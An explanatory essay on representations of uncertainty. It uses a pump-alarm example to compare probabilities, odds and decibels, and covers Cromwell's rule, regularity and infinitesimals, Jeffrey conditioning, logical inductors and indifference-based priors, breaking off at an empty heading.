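# How the representation of uncertainty shapes what an agent can believe and learn

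## What does it mean to choose a representation of uncertainty?

An agent that must act before it knows all the facts needs some way to record how sure it is. It usually uses a probability, a number from 0 to 1 for each proposition on which it has a view, but there are alternatives. Codebreakers in the Second World War kept running totals in logarithms of odds. Some statisticians and philosophers use a set of probabilities where the usual theory has one, and others grade disbelief in whole numbers. Philosophers call these schemes formal representations of belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes them as models of how an ideally rational agent would manage its beliefs. Designers of learning machines must also choose a representation, because a program has to store its uncertainty in some form.

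An agent's *parameterization* is the choice of numbers or structures it uses to store and change its uncertainty. Two parameterizations may differ only in the numbers they give to the same beliefs, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers to the same temperature. They may also differ in which beliefs they allow an agent to hold.

### Conditioning, and a pump that has probably not failed

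A maintenance agent, human or software, looks after a pump. Before it has checked anything, its *credence* that the pump has failed (its degree of belief, as a single probability) is one in a million. Then a pressure alarm sounds. The alarm goes off in half of all failures and in one of every 200 checks when the pump is fine. How worried should the agent be?

The standard theory has two parts. Credences at any one time must behave as probabilities: they lie between 0 and 1, something that is bound to happen gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible things is true is the sum of their separate credences. Over time, the agent learns by *conditioning*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the rule in its usual form. On learning E, and nothing else, the agent's new credence in X is

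$$p(X \mid E) = \frac{p(X \text{ and } E)}{p(E)}.$$

For the pump, the probability of a failure together with an alarm is 0.000001 × 0.5, or 0.0000005. The probability of an alarm from any cause is 0.0000005 + 0.999999 × 0.005, or 0.005000495. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of failure given an alarm, about 0.0001. The alarm has made failure about a hundred times more probable, but the agent should still be very confident that the pump is fine, because alarms from working pumps outnumber alarms from broken ones by about ten thousand to one.

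### The same update in odds and decibels

The *odds* on a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, $O = p/(1-p)$, and one gets back by $p = O/(1+O)$. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. The attraction of odds is that they simplify conditioning. Jaynes (1995), in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, a draft chapter of a textbook that treats probability as an extension of logic, writes the conditioning formula once for a hypothesis and once for its negation and divides one by the other. The awkward term, the overall probability of the evidence, cancels:

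$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p(E \mid H)}{p(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the alarm it is 0.5/0.005, or 100. Odds of 1 to 999,999 become 100 to 999,999, which is again a probability of about 0.0001. To update its odds when the alarm sounds, the agent needs to know only this ratio. An alarm that caught only a tenth of failures, but sounded for only one working pump in a thousand, would have had the same effect because its ratio is also 100.

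Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log-odds*, or logit, is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Jaynes uses base 10 and multiplies by ten, which gives a value in decibels. He had tried natural logarithms, which make the formulas neater, but went back to base 10 because people have little feel for natural logarithms. In the pump example, the log-odds start at −60 decibels and the alarm adds 20, which brings them to −40.

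The unit predates the textbook. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) traces it to Alan Turing, whose statistical assistant he was in 1941. Turing's group recorded weights of evidence on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so they named the unit the "ban" and worked in tenths of it, called decibans. Good thought that a deciban or half-deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can feel.

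Suppose now that more alarms arrive, each independent of the others once one fixes whether the pump has failed.

| Alarms so far | Probability of failure | Odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 : 1,000,000 | −60 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 : 10,000 | −40 |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 1 : 100 | −20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 100 : 1 | +20 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 10,000 : 1 | +40 |

The figures are rounded. Each alarm provides the same evidence, and the last column changes by the same amount each time. The probability column barely changes at first, then jumps by almost 0.5 twice in a row, then barely changes again.

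Each alarm adds 20 decibels only if the independence condition holds. A jammed sensor will sound five times as readily as once, so if jamming is a live possibility, the later alarms add much less. Jaynes shows how this happens with a robot that tests widgets from a box in which either a sixth or a third are defective. The robot also holds a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken down entirely and 99 per cent are defective, which starts at −60 decibels, as the pump does. Every widget turns out to be bad. The first few add roughly 7.7 decibels each to the third hypothesis, because the main alternative is the box with a sixth defective. Later ones add only about 4.7, because by then the main alternative is the box with a third defective. After ten bad widgets the third hypothesis is close to even odds, and the eleventh takes it past them. Evidence still adds up in decibels, but the amount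 each new item adds depends on what came before it. The increments are fixed, as in the table, only when there are just two hypotheses and each gives the evidence a fixed probability, or when only two hypotheses from a longer list are being compared.

### New coordinates or a new kind of belief

Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one finite log-odds, and vice versa, so converting between them loses no information. An agent that stores −60 decibels and an agent that stores 0.000001 have the same opinion about the pump, will accept the same bets on it, and will still agree after the alarm. Probability and log-odds are thus two coordinate systems for one space of beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on the website Read the Sequences, connects this point with Cox's theorem, which shows that any two ways of measuring uncertainty by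 real numbers are translations of each other if they meet certain reasonable-sounding conditions.

Some representations of uncertainty differ from a single probability distribution in more than notation. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent one agent's beliefs, like a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. A *ranking function* assigns propositions whole-number grades of disbelief, from 0 for "not disbelieved" up to infinity for "impossible". Huber, in *Ranking Functions*, credits the idea to work by Wolfgang Spohn from 1988 and 1990.

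Credal sets and ranks count as different kinds of belief state from a single probability because, unlike log-odds, they cannot be converted into one and back again. Suppose the pump is a new model with no service history, and the agent's credal set contains every failure probability from one in ten million to one in a thousand. One could replace the set with some number from the middle, but nobody could recover the set from that number. An agent with a long record of identical pumps might hold the same number for much better reasons. A rank cannot even be converted into a single probability, because a rank of 2 for "the pump has failed" does not fix any particular probability of failure.

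The two choices are also independent. The agent can write the ends of its range as probabilities or as −70 and −30 decibels. If every member of the committee conditions on the alarm, which is the standard rule for credal sets, and they all agree on how reliable the alarm is, the ends of the range move up to −50 and −10 decibels. Using decibels makes the arithmetic easier but doesn't settle whether the agent should use a range.

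### What changes with the choice

The choice of representation determines which states of uncertainty an agent can record. A credal set lets an agent record that it has no definite opinion, which a single probability does not. Probability and log-odds differ only at the ends of their scales. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are ordinary numbers, but the corresponding log-odds are minus and plus infinity, which are not. (Whether an agent should ever hold such extreme beliefs is a separate question.) On a computer, the difference appears before an agent reaches complete certainty. The standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers cannot distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1, so a program that stores probabilities will round that level of confidence up to certainty, while a program that stores log-odds can record it as about 170 decibels.

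The choice of representation affects how easily an agent can update its beliefs and do other calculations. With log-odds, the agent updates by adding the evidence to what it had, while with probabilities it has to multiply and then divide by a total. Probabilities are easier to use when summing over alternatives. Yudkowsky gives the example of finding the chance that a die shows a number from 1 to 4. With probabilities, one adds 1/6 four times and gets 4/6. The odds on each face are 0.2, and adding those four times gives 0.8, when the correct odds are 2. An agent that mostly weighs evidence about one hypothesis therefore has reason to prefer log-odds, and one that mostly sums over alternatives has reason to prefer probabilities. An agent can also switch between the two as needed, because they are coordinates for the same beliefs. It can't do this with credal sets or ranks, which need their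 own update rules.

Changing the representation also changes how far apart two states are. This is the least obvious of the changes and the most important for learning. Yudkowsky compares a move from 0.502 to 0.503 with a move from 0.9999 to 0.99999.

| Move | Gap in probability | Gap in odds | Gap in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.502 to 0.503 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| 0.9999 to 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 90,000 | 10 |

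Measured in probability, the move near the middle is eleven times as long as the other. Measured in decibels of log-odds, it is shorter by a factor of more than 500. The comparison with thermometers fails here, because a Celsius degree is 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees at any temperature, so those two scales always agree about which of two gaps is bigger. Probability and log-odds can disagree about this, by a factor that grows without limit as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

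There is a good case for measuring evidence in decibels, because the distance between two credences in log-odds is the amount of evidence needed to move an agent from one to the other. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good requires that the weight of a piece of evidence depend only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation, that the final probability depend only on that weight and the initial probability, and that the weights of successive pieces of evidence add. He argues that only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets these conditions, apart from a choice of unit. He also objects to measuring support by the difference between two probabilities. That measure gives the same value to a rise from 1/2 to 3/4, a rise from 3/4 to 1, and a rise from 0.9 to 1.15, which is impossible. The rise from 1/2 to 3/4 takes 4.8 decibels of evidence, while the rise from 3/4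 to 1 takes an infinite amount.

That argument settles how to measure evidence, but distances can also be used for other purposes, such as comparing expected costs. Expected cost weights each cost by its probability, so it rises in proportion to probability. If an unnoticed pump failure costs 100,000 euros, raising the probability of failure from 0.502 to 0.503 adds 100 euros to the expected loss from ignoring the pump, while raising it from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 9. For comparing expected losses, then, the distances in the probability column are the correct ones. It seems that each scale has a use for which its distances are correct, and that problems arise when a procedure takes distances from one scale for a purpose that belongs to the other.

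### Why a learner might care when an ideal reasoner does not

An agent that conditions calculates its new credence in one step from the old credence and the evidence, without using any distance between credences. It reaches the same belief whether it works in probabilities, odds or decibels. An ideal reasoner with unlimited precision and no credences of exactly 0 or 1 can therefore choose whichever coordinates are most convenient.

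Many learning systems don't directly compute where a belief should end up. They repeatedly adjust stored numbers in the direction that reduces error, and the size of each step is in the units of whatever the system stores. Suppose one learner stores a probability and uses 0.001 as a small step, while another stores log-odds in decibels and uses 1 as a small step. If both start at one in a million and take one step up, the first reaches about one in a thousand, which is 30 decibels higher and half the distance to even odds on the decibel scale. The second reaches only 1.26 in a million. If both start at 0.5 instead, the first reaches 0.501 and the second 0.557. Which learner moves further therefore depends on where they start.

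Gradient descent, the usual rule for sizing the steps, makes each step proportional to the slope of the error, and this increases the difference between representations. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, work through a case with a single positive number x and an error of (x − 1)². One learner stores x and another stores its square root. Both start at x = 2 and eventually reach the correct value, 1. But with the same error function and learning rate, the learner that stores the root is already at x = 1.07 when the other has only reached 1.61. The change of coordinates has an effect twice, once when the learner measures the slope and again when it converts its step back into a change in x. These two factors multiply, but they would have to cancel for both learners to change x at the same rate. Surace and colleagues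 call this the "wicked-map problem", after a mountaineer who plans the steepest route up a hill on a map that a malicious hotelier has distorted, and so takes a different route to the same summit.

The designer can correct for this distortion. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, point out that ordinary gradient descent implicitly treats one unit of the stored number as the same distance everywhere, whichever coordinates are used. If the designer instead specifies a measure of distance and converts it along with the coordinates, the learner follows the same path in both coordinate systems. This holds exactly only for a learner that moves continuously. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that the natural gradient method, which is valued for not depending on the choice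 of coordinates, achieves this only approximately with steps of practical size. The error grows with the size of the step and with how sharply the change of coordinates bends. It is zero for a linear change such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. The change from probability to log-odds bends most sharply, relative to the distance left to the boundary, close to 0 and 1.

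## Should an agent ever be completely certain?

On the decibel scale, an agent can get as close to certainty as it likes but never reach it, because each nine it adds to a credence of 0.9999 takes another 10 decibels of evidence. Yudkowsky concludes from this, in a 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. He argues that infinity is not an integer, because nobody can reach it by counting and it does not behave like one. People may write 5 + ∞ = ∞, but they cannot then subtract to get ∞ − ∞ = 5. Certainty and impossibility are infinite in log-odds, so an agent would need infinitely strong evidence to reach either.

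Yudkowsky also objects that standard theorems break down at probabilities 0 and 1, for example when an agent conditions on an observation it gave probability 0. His other objection is that real lists of alternatives are never complete. A die can land on its edge or be hit by a meteor, so its six faces don't cover every possible outcome. One could invent a magic symbol for "all possibilities I haven't considered" and give the extended list probability 1, but he would rather have a theory that needs no such symbol. He acknowledges that mathematicians would then have to rederive every theorem that assumes the probabilities of the alternatives sum to 1.

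### What the change of coordinates can show

Whether a value lies at infinity depends on the coordinates. A commenter on the essay gave the example of speed. Distance is speed times time, so the logarithm of distance is the logarithm of speed plus the logarithm of time. On this logarithmic scale a speed of zero is at minus infinity, but cars can still be stationary. Similarly, the formula 1/(p − 0.5) sends a credence of 0.5 to infinity, even though 0.5 is the right credence for heads on a fair coin.

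Log-odds deserve more attention than that formula because distances in log-odds measure evidence. They support the narrower conclusion that an agent whose probability for a hypothesis starts strictly between 0 and 1 cannot reach either end through finitely many observations if each has a finite, nonzero likelihood ratio. Some observations don't meet that condition. If the hypothesis is that every widget in a box is defective, a sound widget has probability 0 under it, so finding one refutes the hypothesis in one step. The agent can avoid this only by allowing that the tester might have misread the gauge, which gives the observation a small positive probability. That is often a fair description of real testing, but it is a claim about how reliable observations are, and a change of coordinates cannot establish it.

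Other commenters objected that probability theory needs 0 and 1. For any A and B, the probabilities of "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither" add up to 1, and one reader asked whether that 1 wasn't a probability. "This toss lands both heads and tails" must have probability 0. The pump calculation also relied on a total of 1, since it divided all cases into a failed pump (0.000001) and a working one (0.999999). Ordinary logic can already do the magic symbol's job with the word "not". "The die shows a number from 1 to 6, or it does not" covers the meteor and any other possibility nobody has thought of.

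Yudkowsky's reply, which a commenter quoted in the discussion, was milder than his title. He asked whether, other things being equal, one could do without this special case. He did not want to remove every special case from mathematics, since that would also exclude the number zero. He mentioned Jaynes's examples of errors that come from putting infinities into a calculation at the start instead of taking a limit at the end, and added that people who claim infinite certainty often do very badly. This position is reasonable, but it concerns which beliefs an agent should hold and gives no reason to remove 0 and 1 from the theory.

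### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians already had such a rule, which Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule in 1991, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken", according to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). Under this rule, a reasoner should give probability 0 only to statements that are logically false and probability 1 only to those that are logically true. All possibilities together can therefore still have probability 1, and contradictions can still have probability 0. Yudkowsky is stricter and would not give probability 1 even to "53 is prime".

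The argument for Cromwell's rule is a short proof about conditioning. Suppose that an agent gives A probability 0 and then learns E, which had some positive probability. "A and E" cannot be more probable than A alone, so

$$p(A \mid E) = \frac{p(A \text{ and } E)}{p(E)} \le \frac{p(A)}{p(E)} = 0.$$

The probability of A therefore stays at 0. If A starts at 1, then "not A" starts at 0 and stays there, so A stays at 1. The proof covers all evidence except evidence with probability 0, for which the formula would divide by zero.

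Imagine two agents in charge of the pump. One starts with a credence of one in a million that the pump has failed, and the other starts with exactly 0. They would agree, to within a fraction of a cent, on the price of any ordinary bet. After five independent alarms the first agent's credence is 0.9999. The second has just seen something that it expected to happen about three times in a trillion, and it still gives failure a probability of 0. Fifty more alarms would change nothing. (A program can also get into this position by accident, if it rounds a very small number to zero.)

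Cromwell's rule still allows credences extremely close to 0 or 1. An agent whose initial credence is 10⁻³⁰⁰ obeys the rule, but needs 150 such alarms to reach even odds. The rule guarantees that enough evidence of the right kind could change the agent's mind, but not that the agent could ever collect that much.

### Regularity and the dart

Philosophers discuss a close relative of Cromwell's rule called *regularity*, which requires an agent to give every possible proposition a probability above zero. The requirement depends on what "possible" means, and Hájek's lecture slides, *Staying Regular?*, consider several readings. It is logically possible that Clinton is the number 17, because no rule of logic forbids it, but a rational agent may surely dismiss it. It is metaphysically possible that no thinking thing exists, but a thinking agent has no reason to give that any credence. Hájek thinks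 the most plausible version concerns what the agent itself considers possible, so that it should give probability 0 only to propositions it is certain are false.

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both argued for regularity in 1980 on the grounds that it prevents the stubbornness of the second pump agent. Another argument, which goes back to John Kemeny and Abner Shimony in 1955, is about betting. If an agent's credence that the pump has failed is 0, then by the usual standard it should regard $0 as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the pump has failed. So it should be willing to give such tickets away. But if the pump could have failed, the agent can lose money by doing this and cannot gain any.

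An agent can easily be regular when there are finitely many possibilities. It can also be regular over an endless list of them, for example by giving the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, although it cannot then give them all the same probability. Regularity becomes a problem with uncountable sets, which are too large for any list, even an endless one. The points on the line from 0 to 1 form such a set. Suppose someone throws an infinitely sharp dart at random at this line. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Adding the points to a list in these stages would eventually include every point with a positive probability. Since no list covers the line, nearly all of its points must have probability 0, even though the dart will land on one of them.

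The proof does not depend on the throw being fair, and similar cases arise without darts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent that spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Its credence that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2, but its credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0, which seems coherent. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) makes the same point about a physical constant that scientists have measured only to within some range. They have not ruled out any exact value in that range, but no positive real number is small enough to be their credence in each one.

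### Infinitely small probabilities

Lewis and Skyrms proposed to save regularity by allowing more numbers to serve as probabilities. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson had constructed the *hyperreals*, which contain the real numbers together with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The construction starts with all the truths of ordinary arithmetic and adds a new symbol c, with the conditions that c is above zero, below 1/2, below 1/3, and so on. For any finite set of these conditions, a small enough real number meets them all. A theorem of logic then guarantees that some number system meets all the conditions at once. If the dart has an infinitesimal probability of landing on each point, no live possibility gets probability 0.

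Timothy Williamson's 2007 objection uses only two fair coins. Someone tosses each coin once per second forever, starting the first coin at second 1 and the other at second 2. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads.

Let x be the probability that the first coin lands heads on every toss, starting at second 1. It has a one-half chance of landing heads at second 1, so the probability that it lands heads at every later second must be 2x. The second coin is tossed at exactly those later seconds, so the probability that it always lands heads should also be 2x. But its tosses are just like the first coin's whole series, started one second later, and the starting time should make no difference, so this probability should also be x. If 2x = x, then x = 0. Making x a nonzero infinitesimal does not help, because 2x would then be a different infinitesimal.

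A defender of infinitesimals has to give up one of the two comparisons. Ruth Weintraub gives up the second, and holds that the later coin is more likely to land heads every time. Easwaran keeps what is intuitive in both by denying that a single number records everything about how likely the agent thinks something is. He gives all three runs of heads probability 0. The first coin's whole run is still less likely than its run from second 2 onwards, because it requires the same heads and one more. The second coin's run is neither more nor less likely than either of these, and he thinks our intuition tells us only that.

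Easwaran uses the same idea against the arguments for regularity. An agent has a set of open possibilities as well as credences. "The dart lands exactly at 1/2" is true in one of those possibilities and a contradiction is true in none, so the agent can tell the two apart even if both have credence 0. It can also decline to give away the dollar tickets, because the deal is exactly neutral in expected value and the open possibility of a loss breaks the tie. Infinitesimals do not prevent stubbornness. Under the ordinary rules, an agent with an infinitesimal credence in a proposition can acquire a substantial one only by learning something that was itself infinitely improbable. An infinitesimal credence in pump failure would stay infinitesimal after five alarms, or five million, much as a credence of 0 would stay at 0.

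A separate dispute is whether infinitesimals can always give every possibility a positive probability. Hájek describes an arms race in which one side enlarges the set of possibilities and the other enlarges the supply of numbers. Alexander Pruss proved that once the numbers are fixed, a large enough set of possibilities always rules out regularity. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, argues in reply that such proofs mistake the role of numbers in measurement, and that every set of events, however large, has a regular hyperreal measure. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers 2018) gives a theory that yields regular probabilities on uncountable sets, and *Hyperreal-Valued Probability Measures Approximating a Real-Valued Measure* (Hofweber and Schindler 2016) proves that a regular hyperreal measure can match any ordinary one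 to within an infinitesimal. Regularity is therefore achievable if we choose the numbers after the set of possibilities. Hájek regards that as a large departure from the usual axioms, which fix the numbers first.

Easwaran's own argument against hyperreal credences is that no physical agent could have them. He assumes that an agent's credences depend on physical facts, that real numbers fully describe those facts, and that the dependence is not too complex for standard set theory without the axiom of choice. That theory cannot prove that any function from real numbers to infinitesimals exists. If he is right, nothing in an agent's brain or circuits could determine which infinitesimal is its credence in an ordinary proposition. He accepts that his assumptions can be challenged and that the argument might not apply to other systems of infinitesimals.

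An agent that one could build can give every consistent sentence a positive probability using only ordinary real numbers. It states its beliefs in finite strings of symbols, and all of those can be listed. For each consistent sentence, its designer can pick a way the world could be that makes the sentence true, then give the first of these a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. The dart example shows that an agent using such numbers cannot give every point on a line a positive probability, but most of those points have no finite description, so the agent could not name them anyway. The drawback is that the agent must favour some possibilities over others because they come earlier in the list.

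### How learning produces certainty

An agent that begins with no extreme credences will still acquire some if it learns by conditioning. Once it conditions on E, its credence in E is p(E | E), which is 1. Suppose the maintenance agent conditions on "this pump's alarm sounded", and the next day a technician shows that the noise came from the pump next door. The agent's credence that the first pump's alarm was silent is already 0, and by the proof above, nothing the technician says can raise it. Conditioning therefore puts the agent in the position that Cromwell's rule is meant to prevent. Hájek's preferred reading of regularity doesn't forbid this, because the agent no longer counts a silent alarm as an open possibility.

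The designer could have the agent condition on something more modest, such as "my log contains an alarm entry", and infer from that whether an alarm sounded. This is often good practice, but it requires a model of all the ways log entries go wrong, and sometimes nobody can say exactly what the agent has learned. In a 1965 example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a gambler thinks that a horse called Mudrunner does exceptionally well on muddy courses. She looks at the dark sky and becomes more confident that the course will be muddy, but not certain of that or of anything else she could put into words.

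Jeffrey's rule allows the evidence to move the credence in E to any value q. Credences conditional on E, and conditional on its negation, stay as they were:

$$p_{\text{new}}(H) = p(H \mid E)\,q + p(H \mid \text{not } E)\,(1-q).$$

Suppose the gambler gives Mudrunner a 0.6 chance of winning on mud and 0.1 on dry ground, and her credence in mud is 0.3. Her credence in a win is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. When the dark sky raises her credence in mud to 0.8, her credence in a win rises to 0.5. If the clouds then part and her credence in mud falls to 0.1, her credence in a win falls to 0.15. Had she instead conditioned on mud when the sky darkened, her credence in mud would have become 1 and her credence in a win 0.6, and conditioning could not have lowered her credence in mud when the sky cleared. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which q, the new credence in mud, is 1.

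The rule doesn't specify where q comes from, which causes trouble when there are several pieces of uncertain evidence. Suppose the sky alone would take her credence in mud from 0.3 to 0.8, and an independent weather report alone would take it from 0.3 to 0.6. If she feeds these two values into the rule one after the other, she ends at 0.6 or 0.8, depending on which came last. In 1978, Hartry Field proposed describing the input by the strength of the evidence, which here means its likelihood ratio. The sky multiplies her odds by 9.3 and the report multiplies them by 3.5, so in either order her odds go from 3 to 7 up to 14 to 1, a probability of 0.93. The choice of input affects what she comes to believe because a probability describes her resulting belief, while a likelihood ratio describes how far the evidence moved it. She must still avoid counting ten looks at the same cloud as ten independent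 pieces of evidence.

Jonathan Weisberg found a problem with Jeffrey's rule that is harder to repair. Suppose an agent looks at a jelly bean and its credence that the bean is red rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Before looking, it thought the lighting had a 0.1 probability of being deceptive, whatever the bean's colour. Jeffrey's rule keeps the credences conditional on colour fixed, so the agent still treats lighting and colour as independent after looking. If it then learns that the lighting was deceptive, its credence in red stays at 0.9, when it should drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jason Konek has developed a more flexible rule in response. The older remedy is to have the agent condition on a proposition about how the bean looks, but this makes the agent certain about appearances again.

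Jeffrey's rule also can't help an agent that has wrongly assigned something a credence of 0, because the rule rescales existing credences and zero times any factor is zero. To give up a certainty, an agent needs a different kind of rule. William Harper proposed such rules in 1976 and 1978, and Isaac Levi did so in 1980. Theorists of all-or-nothing belief later adopted them as their standard axioms, according to Lin (2022) in *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*.

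### Certainty about mathematics

Cromwell's rule lets an agent be certain of logical truths, but an agent may not know which statements those are. Ordinary probability theory does not account for this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a consequence cannot be less probable than what it follows from. So the theory requires an agent to be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

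Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm for reasoners that have to find such things out. It assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow deductive process proves theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Their one requirement is, roughly, that no trader who follows an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from these prices. They call any reasoner that meets this requirement a *logical inductor*.

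In the limit, a logical inductor gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between the two. The proof uses a hypothetical trader with one dollar, who spends 50 cents on a share in the sentence when its price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price sank towards zero, the trader would acquire endlessly many shares for no more than a dollar in total. Because no proof ever rules the sentence out, each share might still pay a full dollar, so the trader's possible profit would be unlimited. A logical inductor's prices cannot allow unlimited possible profit at limited risk, so the price cannot sink to zero. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price cannot rise to 1.

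Garrabrant and colleagues also limit how close an undecided sentence's probability can get to 0 or 1. Its limiting probability is at least C × 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive constant. In decibels, each extra bit of complexity lowers this minimum by about 3. Another theorem covers infinite collections of axioms, such as those of standard set theory. If a collection is consistent and a program can list it, a logical inductor gives a positive probability to all its axioms being true together. An agent that treated the axioms as independent coin tosses would give this a probability of 0.

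However, a logical inductor may break Cromwell's rule on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it remains a logical inductor even if its probabilities are changed on finitely many days, for instance by setting every sentence's probability to 0 on day 23. An agent that updates by conditioning could never recover from such a day, but a logical inductor can because it does not have to compute each day's probabilities by rescaling the previous day's. Whether a probability of 0 is permanent therefore depends on the update rule. The algorithm is far too inefficient to run in practice, though, and the recovery theorems concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so an agent that has to decide today whether to shut down a pump cannot count on having recovered in time.

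## How can an agent express that it does not know?

Cromwell's rule can stop an agent from becoming certain too early, but it doesn't help the agent choose a credence when it has no evidence. Suppose an agent has watched a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and has good reason to think the coin is fair. It has never seen a second coin tossed, and that coin could be biased in either direction by any amount. On the usual view, the agent should have a credence of 0.5 that each coin will land heads on its next toss, even though it has evidence about only the first.

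In 1921 John Maynard Keynes used the word "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. The philosopher James Joyce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, contrasts weight with balance, which is how far the evidence favours one side. A credence of 0.5 records an even balance but leaves out the weight. (Good's weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is a different quantity. If the agent is comparing a bias towards heads with an equal bias towards tails, a head and a tail cancel out in decibels, but both add to weight in Keynes's sense.)

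### Indifference and the box factory

The traditional justification for a credence of 0.5 for the mystery coin is the *principle of indifference*, which says that an agent with no more reason to believe one alternative than another should give them equal credence. This seems harmless for the two sides of a coin, but for a quantity that varies continuously, the resulting credences depend on how the agent describes the quantity.

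*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) uses an example that Bas van Fraassen published in 1989. A factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres, and an agent that knows nothing else about it needs a credence that the next box has sides of at most 1 metre. The length is either at most 1 metre or between 1 and 2, and the agent has no reason to favour either range, so it gives each a credence of 1/2. But it could instead have considered the area of a face, which is at most 4 square metres. It has no reason to favour any of the four ranges of one square metre, so each gets 1/4. A box has sides of at most 1 metre exactly when its faces have an area of at most 1 square metre, so the agent's credence in the same outcome is 1/2 if it considers length, 1/4 if it considers area and, by the same reasoning, 1/8 if it considers volume.

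The answers differ because lengths between 1 and 2 metres take up half of the length scale, three-quarters of the area scale and seven-eighths of the volume scale. An agent that already has a belief about length can convert it into a belief about area without changing its opinion, just as it can convert probabilities to log-odds. The principle of indifference is for agents that have no belief to convert, and the belief it gives them depends on the choice of coordinates.

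Jon Williamson responds that the evidence determines which quantity is basic. An agent told that the factory picks side lengths at random should spread its credence evenly over length and work out its credences for area from that. This is sensible if a machine really does set the length at random, but then the agent knows something about the mechanism. Often the agent has no such clue. Climate scientists, for instance, can describe the same feature of a cloud by how long ice stays in it or by how fast the ice falls. Because each is the inverse of the other, an even spread over one is uneven over the other.

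### Predicting from a single success

The same problem affects how an agent learns. Suppose it tries a new repair procedure once, and the procedure works. To decide how much credence to give to the procedure working next time, the agent needs a *prior*, which is its distribution of credence, before the trial, over the possible values of the procedure's unknown long-run success rate θ.

The most obvious choice is a prior that is uniform in θ. Because a success has probability θ, observing one multiplies the density at each value by θ. The new density is 2θ once the agent has rescaled it to a total of 1, and its credence in another success is the average rate under that density:

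$$\int_0^1 \theta \cdot 2\theta \, d\theta = \frac{2}{3}.$$

An agent that works in log-odds could just as well spread its credence evenly over log-odds instead of rates. Log-odds change by 1/(θ(1−θ)) per unit change in the rate θ, so this prior, named after J. B. S. Haldane, has a density over rates proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)). Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior between Haldane's and the uniform prior over rates, with a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)).

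All three belong to a family that Bradley describes. After h successes in n trials, the agent's credence in another success is

$$\frac{\lambda/2 + h}{\lambda + n}.$$

The number λ works like a stock of imaginary trials, half of them successes, which the agent adds to the real ones.

| Prior | λ | Credence after 1 success in 1 trial | Credence after 9 successes in 10 | Prior credence that θ is between 0.1 and 0.9 |
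|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 2 | 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Jeffreys | 1 | 3/4 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Haldane (uniform in log-odds) | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The Haldane values for the prior and for one trial are only formal. The log-odds scale is infinitely long, so an even spread over it has an infinite total and cannot be rescaled to total 1. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. The total is still infinite after one success, and the credence of 1 is the formula's limit as λ shrinks to 0. Once the agent has seen at least one success and one failure, it has an ordinary distribution.

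Haldane's prior is extreme on the scale of rates, although it looks like the least committed of the three on the log-odds scale. Any finite range of log-odds is a negligible part of an infinite line, so nearly all the credence is on rates indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Bradley points out that an agent with λ = 0 is certain, before seeing any trials, that every trial will turn out the same way. After ten trials the three priors give fairly similar predictions, and with more data those predictions all approach the observed frequency. The predictions differ most when evidence is scarce, which is when an agent most needs a way to express ignorance.

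### What Jeffreys' rule fixes

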